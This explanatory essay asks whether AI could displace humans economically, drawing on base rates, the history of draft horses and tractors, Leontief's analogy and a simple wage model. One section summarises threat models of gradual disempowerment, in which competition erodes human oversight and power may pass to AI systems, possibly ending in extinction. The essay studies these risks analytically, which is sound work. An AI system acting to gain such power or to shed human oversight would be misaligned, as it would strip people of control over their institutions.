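# Historical displacement as a guide to whether AI will outcompete humans

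## Base rates, reference classes and the four outcomes in dispute

As artificial intelligence (AI) takes on more paid work, economists and AI researchers are again asking whether machines could leave humans without economic value, and perhaps without political power. This has never happened to humanity as a whole, so people who want to judge how likely it is tend to start from past cases of displacement, the loss of an economic role because something else fills it more cheaply or better. Engines displaced draft horses, and power looms displaced hand-weavers. Firms also fail, and ruling classes lose power. People draw opposite conclusions depending on which of these cases they look at first.

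Someone who takes horses as the reference class expects humans to become obsolete. The comparison is usually attributed to Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, who made it in 1983. But Edwards points out in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (2026) that the familiar line in the title is a later shortening. Leontief wrote that the role of humans as the most important factor of production would diminish, as the role of horses had before it disappeared. The short version sounds more like a claim about the size of the population than about its economic role, and the number of American horses did collapse once engines had taken over their work.

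People who judge AI by two centuries of new jobs expect adaptation. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs whom Edwards quotes, observe that only 40% of today's workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, appeals to the record of technology in general, arguing that it has made lives better. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the stronger claim that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, contrasts that remark with the view of the economist Anton Korinek, who holds that AI able to match people in all areas would not be another Industrial Revolution. Korinek could accept Andreessen's claim about every past technology and still deny that AI belongs in the same reference class.

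### Base rates and priors

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of a given kind. A reference class is the set of past cases whose base rate a forecaster applies to a new case. The prior is the probability the forecaster gives the outcome before considering evidence specific to the new case.

A textbook chapter, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), estimates the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be President of the United States on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full four years, which gives 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and five presidents had left office sooner than that. Without those five, the figure is 49 out of 53, or 92%. Another possible reference class is people aged 78, who die at a rate of about 5.1% a year, which gives roughly an 85% chance of surviving the term.

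Each of these classes is defensible. Biden was president on the day, but all of the figures made that likely, so the outcome does little to show which was best. Any of them could serve as a prior and then be adjusted for facts about Biden. The chapter cuts his risk of natural death from 15% to 10.5% because he is rich and rich people live longer. It then adds 3.5% for assassination and about 2% for resignation, removal or a coup, which brings the probability that he would be president back to 84%.

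Eight percentage points of disagreement is tolerable, but *Base Rates and Reference Classes* also describes a case where the method went badly wrong. An article about the 2016 election placed Donald Trump among candidates who entertain the press but could never be president. No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was zero, which the article raised to 3% because Trump was polling well. The class was flawed because its definition assumed the answer. Classes such as "technologies that people needlessly feared" and "creatures replaced by something better" would have the same defect. It is hard to choose a class for AI that avoids it, and much of the dispute over historical analogies is about this problem.

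### Four outcomes that often travel together

An outcome has to be defined before anyone can count how often it occurred, and "AI will outcompete humans" can mean at least four things. *Relative decline* means that people receive a smaller share of total income. *Wages below subsistence* means that a person's work earns less than it costs to keep that person alive and able to work. *Loss of political control* means that people can no longer steer or replace the institutions that govern them. *Loss of population* means fewer people or, in the extreme, none.

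A hypothetical island shows how far apart these outcomes are. A thousand islanders live by fishing and earn all of the island's income, $10 million a year. Then a company arrives with automated trawlers. Ten years later the island's income is $100 million, of which the islanders earn $15 million by repairing the boats and feeding visitors. Their share has dropped from 100% to 15%, but if prices have not changed, they are 50% richer. This is a relative decline that most of them would probably vote for.

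Then the company brings in machines that do the repairs and the cooking, and wages fall below subsistence. The islanders still elect the council, which taxes the catch and pays every household enough to live on. Some years later the company, whose taxes fund everything the council does, gets to choose the councillors. The islanders have now lost political control, but the payments continue and the population holds steady. It would fall only if the payments stopped or the company decided to take the land under the houses.

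Things don't have to happen in this order either. The company could have taken over the council in its first year, while wages were at their highest. Or the islanders could have had so few children that their numbers fell while they were rich and governed themselves.

Published arguments easily conflate these outcomes. For example, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that a falling labour share (the fraction of total income that pays for human work) does not entail falling demand for labour, because total income can grow faster than labour's share shrinks. He thinks the United States may be in that position now. If the labour share halves while the economy triples, total pay rises by half. But a particular worker's wage can fall even as total pay rises.

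Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction. They define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it, and they allow that people might still survive and even prosper. They argue that extinction needs a separate case because people live in many places and in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself imply that everyone dies. They also hold that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, which is a good rule for historical cases too.

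### Workers, occupations, firms, classes and species

Past cases also differ in the unit that was displaced, which may be a worker, an occupation, a firm, a social class or a species. A unit can disappear without harming the people in it. When a firm closes, its staff can move to a competitor within days. An occupation can vanish because young people stop entering it, while its incumbents, the people already in the role when displacement begins, work until they retire. A class can lose its rank and keep its money. A species is the exception, because it dies out only when its last member dies, but it can still lose its economic role and survive, as the horse did.

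Healthy figures for one unit can also hide damage to another. Tawil opens with the finding that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. People who expect adaptation favour this statistic, and it is good evidence that new kinds of work appeared on a large scale. But it describes occupations, and does not show whether the people whose work disappeared got the new jobs, how long they waited or what they earned in the meantime. Tawil also cites the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread. That could have happened however much new work appeared elsewhere in the economy.

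Polls about AI usually concern another unit, the individual worker. According to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), the average American sees a 22% chance of losing their job within five years, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09. Someone could be right to expect to lose their job and still see none of the four outcomes, because people often lose jobs and find others. A base rate applies only to the kind of unit it was calculated from. The rate at which firms disappear can't be used to estimate how often employees fall into poverty, and neither rate can be used for humanity, because humanity is the only member of its class.

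### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

These distinctions matter most for the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that humans could lose influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. No AI system would have to seek power, because people and organisations following their ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this loss.

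Voting and consumer choice are the visible reasons institutions serve people, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that institutions have depended on human work. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders. Similarly, firms produce what people want largely because people have earned money to spend. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output.

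AI could remove a state's dependence on its citizens. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to the work that remained. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may become a general substitute for people, able to do nearly all the work they do. A state could then raise its revenue from AI profits and automate its police, so it would have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

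Competition then pushes companies and states to give up human control. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision falls behind one that drops it, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning risks falling behind its rivals. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people whose labour no longer sells, they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them, which is roughly the position the islanders were in before the company chose their council.

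Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less control over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper treats extinction as a plausible end point. Its historical evidence supports some of these outcomes better than others. Its closest precedent is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or similar revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens, and tends to be less accountable to them. This precedent is relevant to loss of political control, but it is not evidence that wages will fall below subsistence, still less that populations will disappear. Rentier states also still need human officials and soldiers.

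It is also somewhat uncertain who would hold the power that most people lost. Much of the earlier debate was about power passing to a small group of humans, while Kulveit and colleagues add the possibility that it passes to AI systems. Either outcome would count as a loss of political control for everyone outside that group.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the hypothesis every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and sometimes reverse course. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the firms that gain from replacing people would spend part of the gain on lobbying and persuasion, and that automated surveillance could stop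 protest before it had any effect. Both sides therefore expect opposition, but they disagree about whether it would still work by the time people mounted it.

### Why consult history for something new

Kulveit and colleagues remark that institutions' dependence on people is hard to appreciate because no one has ever seen institutions without it. If they are right, there is no past case of what they describe, and it is unclear what a base rate could contribute.

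*Base Rates and Reference Classes* explains a forecasters' rule of thumb for events that have never happened. If an event has had *n* opportunities to occur and hasn't occurred, the probability that it occurs next time is 1/(*n* + 2). By this rule, someone who was late to both of your first two meetings has a 25% chance of being on time for the third. If a forecaster counts 18 earlier waves of mechanisation, none of which caused permanent mass unemployment, the rule gives 1 in 20 for the next wave. A second forecaster might reply that none of the 18 involved a general substitute for human work, so *n* is zero and the rule gives 50%. That 50% contains no information about AI, because it comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption that every underlying probability is equally likely. The same assumption would have given George Washington, the first president, an even chance of resigning.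 When The Economist calls mass unemployment from AI unprecedented, the first forecaster can find that reassuring, while the second can take it as an admission that nobody knows how likely it is.

History is more useful for judging parts of the argument than the whole. Machines have undercut skilled workers before, firms that were slow to adopt them have lost out to competitors, and some rulers have found income that did not depend on their subjects. We can study each of these precedents, and without them we would have to guess at the same steps from theory. The early stages may also look familiar. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone, and workers have long competed with people who had better tools.

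The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the spread of earlier technologies such as electricity is the right guide to AI's effects, but only until a discontinuity occurs. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) names recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as one possible cause. Jedlička relies less on history, using analogies mainly to suggest mechanisms, without implying that AI will repeat any one historical case.

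Some authors use history to estimate how many jobs AI will displace, whereas Schlott and Andreessen use it only to predict the direction of the effect. Briggs and Dong, in the Goldman Sachs research that Edwards reports, assume that AI will raise labour productivity by 15%, apply the past relationship between such gains and job losses, and conclude that 6–7% of jobs will be displaced during adoption. They expect unemployment to peak about 0.6 percentage points higher as a result. Their estimate depends on the assumption that a given productivity gain from AI will displace about as many jobs as the same gain did with earlier technologies. Anyone who reasons from the displacement of horses will reject that assumption.

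## How engines displaced the draft horse, 1840 to 1960

The number of working horses kept rising until about 1910, even though canals and railways had taken over some of their work. Up to that point, the history of the draft horse would have supported people who expect humans to adapt to AI. The number collapsed later, as the internal combustion engine gradually became a general substitute for the horse, first in towns and then on farms.

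### Railways and the demand for horses

A horse can move about 50 times as much weight by towing a canal boat as by pulling a cart. Some observers therefore expected canals to put many horses out of work, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay that compares horses with human workers. But cheaper transport led people to send far more goods, and total demand for horses at least held steady. Canals also employed horses directly. Ann Norton Greene, a historian of technology, notes that thousands worked on the Erie Canal in New York State, and that two could pull a boat carrying 50 to 80 tons.

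Railways were a greater threat to draft horses because locomotives did the pulling. Before the Liverpool to Manchester line opened in 1830, 22 regular coaches and about seven extra ones ran between the towns. Together they could carry 688 passengers a day, according to an 1832 account in The Peel Web's *The benefits of railways*. The railway carried an average of 1,070 a day, cut the journey from four hours to an hour and three-quarters, and halved the price of an inside seat. Four of the 29 coaches were still running in early 1831, and only one by 1833, according to *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), an essay on Victorian transport.

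Towns that depended on the coaching trade suffered too. Doncaster, a staging post in the north of England, had 258 horses in 1839. By 1845, five years after the railway reached it, the town had 60, and property there had lost at least a quarter of its value.

Elsewhere in Britain the railways created work for horses. Horses took passengers and freight to and from stations, and pulled the cabs, omnibuses and delivery carts that growing cities needed. *A horse-drawn society?* gives 103,000 horses in commercial passenger transport in 1851 and 464,000 in 1901. Over the same period the number pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000, so the combined total grew 4.4-fold. The freight figure had risen further, to 832,000, by 1911. Railway companies owned many horses themselves, and the four biggest in Britain still kept 18,083 road horses in 1923, by the LMS Society's count.

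Horse prices rose as well. The London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type in 1872. None of this did much for Doncaster, because the new work was where the trains and the crowds were. A coach owner elsewhere had to move there or go without it.

The American pattern was similar, though the best-known figure for it is probably too high. Greene considers the steam railroad the most important cause of the growth in horse use. She notes that in the 1850s the network expanded from 9,000 to 30,000 miles and the number of horses and mules rose by 67%, to over 8 million. But in the census figures that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) later compiled, the 1850 total covers only animals on farms, while the 1860 total includes 1.19 million horses kept elsewhere. Horses on farms alone rose by 44%, according to USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles*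 (1925). Railroads were not the only cause of that smaller rise, because farmers were also buying horse-drawn reapers, rakes and threshers then.

The United States depended on horses. When influenza left most of them unable to work in 1872, the streets of Philadelphia emptied. In Boston, a fire burned for three days and destroyed 776 buildings, partly because the horses that pulled the fire engines were sick. Greene estimates that horses supplied half of American energy in 1870 and a third in 1900. Their share was falling decades before they lost their work, even as their numbers grew.

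Electric trolleys replaced the horses that pulled streetcars before the combustion engine arrived. Philadelphia's streetcar companies had owned more than 5,000 horses, and trolleys had replaced most of them by 1900, according to Greene's *Horses* in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. Yet the United States had 8% more horses off farms in 1910 than in 1900, because there was so much more to haul around the cities. Canals, railways and trolleys had not ended the use of horses by then.

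### When the number of horses peaked

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), an economic history of the farm tractor, is the main source for what happened next in the United States. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. The number off farms began to fall sooner and fell much faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

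Other publications give other peaks, mostly because they count different animals. The Victorian Web cites 27.5 million horses and mules in 1910, a total that includes animals off farms. If we leave out the mules, the USDA bulletin has about 23 million horses for the same year, of which 19.8 million lived on farms. The choice also affects the date. Horses off farms were disappearing after 1910, so a series that includes them tends to peak early. Mules were still spreading to more farms between 1910 and 1920, so a series that includes them tends to peak late. (The 3.45 million off farms in 1910 apparently includes mules, since the census found only 3.18 million horses there.)

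The date of the peak also depends on which ages are counted. Olmstead and Rhode's count of working-age animals, those three years and over, peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, five years after the total. England's working horses peaked earlier, at 3.25 million in 1901, according to *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* in The Geography of Transport Systems.

Sources also differ on how fast American city horses disappeared. According to the Philadelphia encyclopedia, their number fell by half between 1910 and 1930, whereas Olmstead and Rhode's off-farm figures imply a drop of almost 90% in 15 years. Olmstead and Rhode also estimate that the cropland used to feed off-farm animals shrank from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930. This supports the steeper decline only weakly, because the cropland estimates may be based on the same head counts.

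Trucks replaced more city horses than cars did, since few city residents had owned a horse. Greene adds that cost was only part of the reason for the change. Reformers wanted horses off the streets because of manure, accidents and cruelty to the animals, and because they disliked the streetcar and haulage monopolies that used horses. In her view, the horse declined because people came to believe it was holding the country back. That may be right about cities, where the switch was quick and politically popular, but it explains less about farms, which kept horses for another generation.

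### What early tractors could not do

*Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) reports that American farmers had only about 1,000 gasoline tractors in 1910. The first models weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. They could plough fields and drive threshing machines, but only where the ground was hard and dry.

William White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (2008) explains why a tractor that did little except plough was still worth having. Ploughing took so much power that farmers often kept one or two more horses than they needed for the rest of the year. Although such a tractor could not replace the whole team, it could replace these extra horses, as long as it cost less than keeping them.

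In 1915 a tractor maker's sales booklet told farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. The tractors then on sale could not replace horses entirely. Even the Fordson, the small tractor that Henry Ford began to mass-produce in 1917 and was selling for $395 by 1922, was too heavy and sat too low to weed a field of growing maize or cotton.

Manufacturers then adapted the tractor to the horse's remaining jobs, one at a time. From 1922 International Harvester offered the power take-off, a turning shaft that let the tractor's engine drive a mower or harvester directly. Its Farmall, introduced in 1924, could plough and also stood high enough to work between rows of growing crops. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them. A smaller model followed in 1934 for farms that had only one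 horse or mule to replace. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses at all.

Gross (2018), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, distinguishes how many people use a technology from how many things they use it for. Tractors spread rapidly wherever they could already do the work, but spread to other work only after new designs made it possible. A forecaster in 1920 could have measured how fast farmers were adopting tractors quite accurately and still learned very little about how fast tractors would take on new tasks.

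### Cheaper horses and the end of breeding

Tractors also made horses and their feed cheaper. Farmers who bought a tractor needed fewer horses, and after inflation a mature horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and between 1880 and 1920 draft animals consumed the output of roughly 27% of the country's cropland. As horses disappeared, land became available for other crops, and tractors raised yields by getting the work done on time. The extra output lowered crop prices, including the price of feed, and hay cost half as much in 1930 as in 1910.

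So the tractor made horses cheaper. This helps to explain why older studies kept finding that horses and tractors cost about the same to use. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the costs were close because horse prices had fallen. The similar costs therefore don't show that the tractor had little advantage, since the studies measured a market that was still adjusting to it.

The adjustment had limits, because feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. Somebody also had to look after the animal every day, even when it did no work, and cheaper hay did not lower the cost of that labor. By 1944, American farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year caring for draft animals than around 1920, compared with the 940 million hours that tractors saved them in the fields.

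A tractor could be profitable even where it didn't lower the cost of working an acre. It did the work faster, so a family could farm more land without hiring anyone. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had taken on more land, an average of 120 acres.

Low prices gave owners reason to keep the horses they had but discouraged breeders from raising more. The expense of rearing a grown horse had already been paid, so however little the horse would fetch at auction, its owner had reason to keep it as long as its work was worth more than its upkeep. A breeder still had to decide whether to pay for three years of rearing. If, for example, rearing cost $150 and a grown horse sold for $100, it would make sense to buy a horse but not to raise one.

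Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of these two figures "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of producing another. Breeding loses money when Dobbin's q is below 1, and in the example it is 0.67.

The estimates of the ratio over time start from a 1912 government survey of the cost of raising a horse to the age of three, adjusted for later changes in the prices of grain, hay, labour, land and credit. Between 1914 and 1960 the ratio and the breeding rate moved closely together. Both fell sharply in the early 1920s, recovered a little in the mid-1930s and then fell again. A permanent 10% drop in the ratio was associated with a fall of roughly 7–9% in the number of foals per horse, spread over several years.

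This is a correlation within a single market, but prices probably drove breeding. American breeders had cut back when horse prices fell in the mid-1890s, long before tractors mattered. Horses also had no control over their own breeding, which is one difficulty in applying the case to human wages.

Breeding collapsed quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed studs peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds a decade later. By 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million horse and mule foals a year needed to keep the population steady.

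Officials noticed this well before most farms had a tractor. "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight", a USDA article from the mid-1920s, correctly predicted that there would soon be far fewer work animals, but farmers did not go short of power as it expected. Meanwhile, the average age of the existing animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

### Horses and tractors on the same farms

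Tractors supplied most of the new power on farms well before most farms gave up their draft animals. From the mid-1920s on, horses accounted for only 15 to 30% of the new power that farmers added each year, except in 1932 and 1933, at the bottom of the Depression. That estimate rates tractors by the power they could deliver through a belt, which favors them more than rating them by how hard they could pull, but Olmstead and Rhode found that using pulling power would hardly change the pattern. In 1940, most farms still kept horses or mules.

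Their figures for existing power and for farms show the long overlap:

| Year | Power from animals (million horsepower) | Power from tractors (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of power | Farms with tractors | Farms with horses or mules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 4% | about 93% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | 14% | 80% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 23% | 72% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 47% | 54% |
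| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 72% (1959) | 31% (1959) |

In 1940, 53% of farms had draft animals and no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had a tractor and no draft animals. About four in five farms with tractors therefore still kept draft animals, mainly because many of their tractors could not do every job and a horse they already owned was cheap to keep using. The Depression also slowed the change. Most tractor makers had gone out of business in the 1920s, and those that remained barely cut their prices during the slump.

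The South was the slowest region to switch to tractors. In 1940 tractors supplied 79% of farm power in the Pacific states but only 31% in the group of southern states that includes Alabama and Mississippi. This was partly because southern farms were small and cotton picking needed many workers, and partly because horses became cheaper as northern farmers and city firms got rid of theirs. Horse prices were linked across the country, and in those southern states they halved between 1920 and 1925, when only 1.3% of farms there had a tractor. Caterpillar tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South to keep them off the local market.

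Animal counts also overstate how much work horses and mules did, because many of those left by the mid-1950s were rarely used. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a USDA report, gives results from a random survey of farms for 1956. About a third of farms used a horse or mule on at least one day that year, and two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days. The average horse-drawn planter covered 16 acres, down from 36 in 1941.

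The table also shows the clearest difference from the railway age. American farms had more than four and a half times as much power in 1960 as in 1910, on roughly the same area of harvested cropland. Farmers' demand for power had grown, just as demand for transport grew in the nineteenth century. But a locomotive could not deliver a parcel to a house, so more trains meant more work for horses. The tractor of the 1940s left no comparable work for horses, and they supplied none of the added power.

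People received most of the benefit. Steckel and White estimate that mechanised farming made American national income 8% higher in 1954 than it would have been with the farm technology of 1910. But Olmstead and Rhode conservatively estimate that tractors had also removed the need for 1.7 million farm workers by 1960, about 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

### What happened to the animals

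Most of the evidence suggests that, at least until the 1940s, the horse population fell because farmers let working animals grow old without replacing them, rather than killing them. Csorba compares the yearly fall in the number of horses and mules on farms with the number slaughtered in federally inspected plants. In 1940 the number on farms fell by 314,000, and the plants slaughtered about 19,000, or 6% of that. Olmstead and Rhode suggest that farmers' affection for their animals was one reason the figure was so low. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a machine, which must have slowed the change a little.

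Slaughter became much more common after the war. The plants processed a record 357,000 animals in 1952, mostly for dog and cat food, and the number slaughtered in 1956 equaled 49% of that year's decline in population. Csorba's yearly figures for 1940 to 1958 add up to about 3.4 million animals slaughtered, equal to 30% of the total decline of 11.4 million.

That percentage is rough. It leaves out animals killed outside inspected plants, so it understates the share slaughtered. But foals were still being born, so more animals died or left than the net decline shows, and the true share that went to these plants was lower. Csorba gives no slaughter figures for the 1920s and 1930s, when the population fell from about 26 million to under 15 million. The rising average age suggests that most horses in those decades lived out their lives.

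The number of horses later recovered, but their work did not come back. On 1 January 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses, including 3.2 million on farms, more than in 1960. People kept almost all of them for recreation. A few paid roles remain, such as racing and pony rides, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that these tend to require an actual horse.

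## The argument that human labour could lose its value as horse labour did

Wassily Leontief compared workers with draft horses at least four years before he wrote the sentence that made the comparison famous. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) criticised the usual measure of productivity, which divides output by the number of workers. If we divide each year's harvest by the number of horses left on farms, horses seem to become more productive every year as tractors replace them. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that workers are secure.

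In the same article, Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses", because people can reason and vote. He expected workers to fare in the market much as horses had, and he wanted governments to step in.

### Leontief's sentence and its shorter versions

Leontief's 1983 chapter, which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, begins by arguing that earlier machines made workers more valuable. The machines took over physical effort, but people still had to guide the increasingly complicated equipment. Leontief thought computers would reverse this by taking over that task too. In principle, he argued, a machine could replace any worker who followed specific instructions. Human work would then no longer be the most important factor of production. He compared this with "the role of horses in agricultural production", which tractors had first reduced and then ended.

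Most people know a shortened version of the sentence. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) replaces "in agricultural production" with an ellipsis and ends the quotation before the mention of tractors. Edwards's footnote also omits the phrase. Without it, a remark about horses in farm work reads as one about horses in general, and the familiar headline turns it into one about the fate of humans.

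These versions also leave out Leontief's qualifications. He thought machines could not replace creative imagination, and he expected shorter working hours and income support to deal with much of the problem.

In the chapter, Leontief also answers the common objection that displaced workers can always win back jobs by accepting less pay. He agreed that a wage cut delays replacement, just as a smaller ration of oats could have kept some horses at work a little longer. But he expected tractors to keep improving without limit, while a horse's ration could be cut only so far, and he thought there was even less room to cut people's wages.

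The chapter has done badly as a forecast. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has stayed far below that for most of the time since. Median real wages have not fallen. This record is a reason to doubt any date predicted from the analogy, but it is weaker evidence against the mechanism, because the computers of the following decades could not do most of what workers did.

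### Jones's essay and the four premises

Andy Jones, an early researcher at the AI company Anthropic, also uses the analogy in *Horses* (2025), the text of a short talk. He argues that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. He writes that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, with no noticeable effect on horses for the first 120 years, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

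Jones's other evidence comes from his own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at about a thousandth of his cost.

Neither Leontief nor Jones sets out the argument step by step, but it needs four premises:

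1. Machines that could do only some of a horse's work left horses in demand.
2. A general substitute, able to do nearly all of it, did not.
3. AI will become a general substitute for people.
4. Work that earns less than the worker's upkeep comes to an end.

The history of canals, railways and tractors supports the argument's claim about horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that an economist in the early 1900s could have accused worried observers of a "lump of equine labor fallacy", the mistake of thinking there is only so much work for horses to do. Those observers would have turned out to be right. Economists today make the same accusation against people who fear automation.

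A new machine can also make an older resource more valuable. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey's question, "Are you coal, or are you a horse?" Steam engines burned coal, so better engines made coal owners rich, but they did not enrich horse breeders. People who expect workers to benefit from AI think human labour will be like coal, something the new machines need more of as they spread.

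Whether AI will ever be general enough is a separate dispute. Several economists deny that the conclusion follows even if it is.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of feed

Economists' first reply to this argument is comparative advantage. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call it "nonsensical" to predict that machines will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage over people in everything. They are right as a matter of logic, because even if a machine is better than a person at every task, the person has a comparative advantage where the machine's lead is smallest, unless that lead is the same in every task. Two pages later they write that the law of comparative advantage "strongly suggests" most workers will still have useful tasks. Critics often quote the two passages as if they were one.

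*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an invented example to show why comparative advantage did not help horses. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre it ploughs means 10 ton-miles less hauling, while each acre the horse ploughs means only 5 less. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

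Suppose a farmer owns one of each, has three acres to plough every day, and can sell any spare hauling:

| Arrangement | Hauling by tractor | Hauling by horse | Total ton-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor ploughs all three acres, no horse | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Tractor ploughs all three acres, horse hauls | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Tractor ploughs two acres, horse ploughs one | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Putting the horse to ploughing, its comparative advantage, doubles what it adds, from 5 ton-miles of hauling a day to 10. But the farmer also has to feed it. If hauling sells for 10 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, it brings in a dollar a day and the farmer keeps it. If tractors become common and the price of hauling drops to 5 cents, the horse brings in 50 cents and the farmer is better off without it, even though it ploughs as well as before and ploughing is still its comparative advantage.

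Comparative advantage shows how to divide work between two parties, assuming both remain available, but not whether either will earn enough to live on. Cheaper feed helped horses for a while, but the labour of looking after them did not get cheaper.

DeLong made a similar complaint in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), a reply to Mokyr and colleagues. He replaced "workers" with "horses" in their reassurance about workers and observed that someone could have written the result a century earlier with equal confidence.

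Mokyr and colleagues claim less than this exchange suggests. They say that most workers will have useful tasks, but they also think that some classes of workers may need income redistribution to top up their wages, and that governments may have to provide more food, housing and health care. A person can have a useful task and still earn too little from it to live on. On that point they are closer to the pessimists than the famous quotation implies.

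Their explanation of why early nineteenth-century fears proved wrong also poses a problem for optimists. Mechanisation, they write, could replace only a limited number of human activities, and it raised demand for others, such as supervising factories and repairing machines. DeLong's explanation is that every machine from the potter's wheel to the assembly line needed a human brain to control it. In both explanations, machines could replace only part of what humans do, so two centuries of experience with them is little guide to the effects of a machine that could replace human labour in general.

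### How fast workers' tools would have to improve

People differ from horses in that better technology can make them more productive. In the comments under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author, who posts as Tim H, offers a small model of when that would be enough. An economy makes one product in two ways. People make some of it using equipment, and fully automatic machines make the rest. If capital's share of income in the human part is one third, the traditional figure, total output is

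$$Y = H L^{2/3} K_1^{1/3} + R K_2$$

Here *L* is the number of workers, *K*₁ is the equipment they use, and *K*₂ is the equipment that runs without them. *H* measures technology that augments people and *R* measures full automation.

Owners move equipment to wherever it earns more, until an extra machine earns the same in both places. An extra automatic machine always adds *R*. An extra machine in workers' hands adds less the more of them each worker already has. Setting the two equal gives the equipment per worker:

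$$\frac{K_1}{L} = \left(\frac{H}{3R}\right)^{3/2}$$

As automation improves relative to workers' tools, owners take equipment away from people. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, and substituting the expression above gives

$$w = \frac{2}{3} H \left(\frac{H}{3R}\right)^{1/2}$$

So the wage rises with *H* to the power 1.5 and falls with the square root of *R*. Its growth rate is 1.5 times that of *H* minus half that of *R*, so the wage stays level if *H* grows a third as fast as *R*.

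If human-augmenting technology improves by 2% a year and full automation by 10%, the first raises the wage by 3% a year and the second lowers it by 5%, so the wage falls by about 2% a year (1.8% with annual compounding). It is 30% lower after 20 years and has halved after 39. Human-augmenting technology would have to improve by about 3.3% a year to keep the wage constant.

At these rates, wages would take much longer to fall below subsistence. Someone who starts out earning ten times the cost of subsistence would reach that level after about 128 years. If automation improved by 30% a year and workers' tools still by 2%, it would take about 23 years. These growth rates are illustrations, and nobody has measured *R*, so the model can't be used to tell which figure is closer to the truth. It does show that even under pessimistic assumptions, wages may start falling generations before they become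 too low to live on.

The model also relies on strong assumptions. Automatic machines make exactly the same product as people do, which is close to assuming a general substitute for human labour from the start. Because there is only one product, nobody can spend their savings on something that only people make.

### People who use machines

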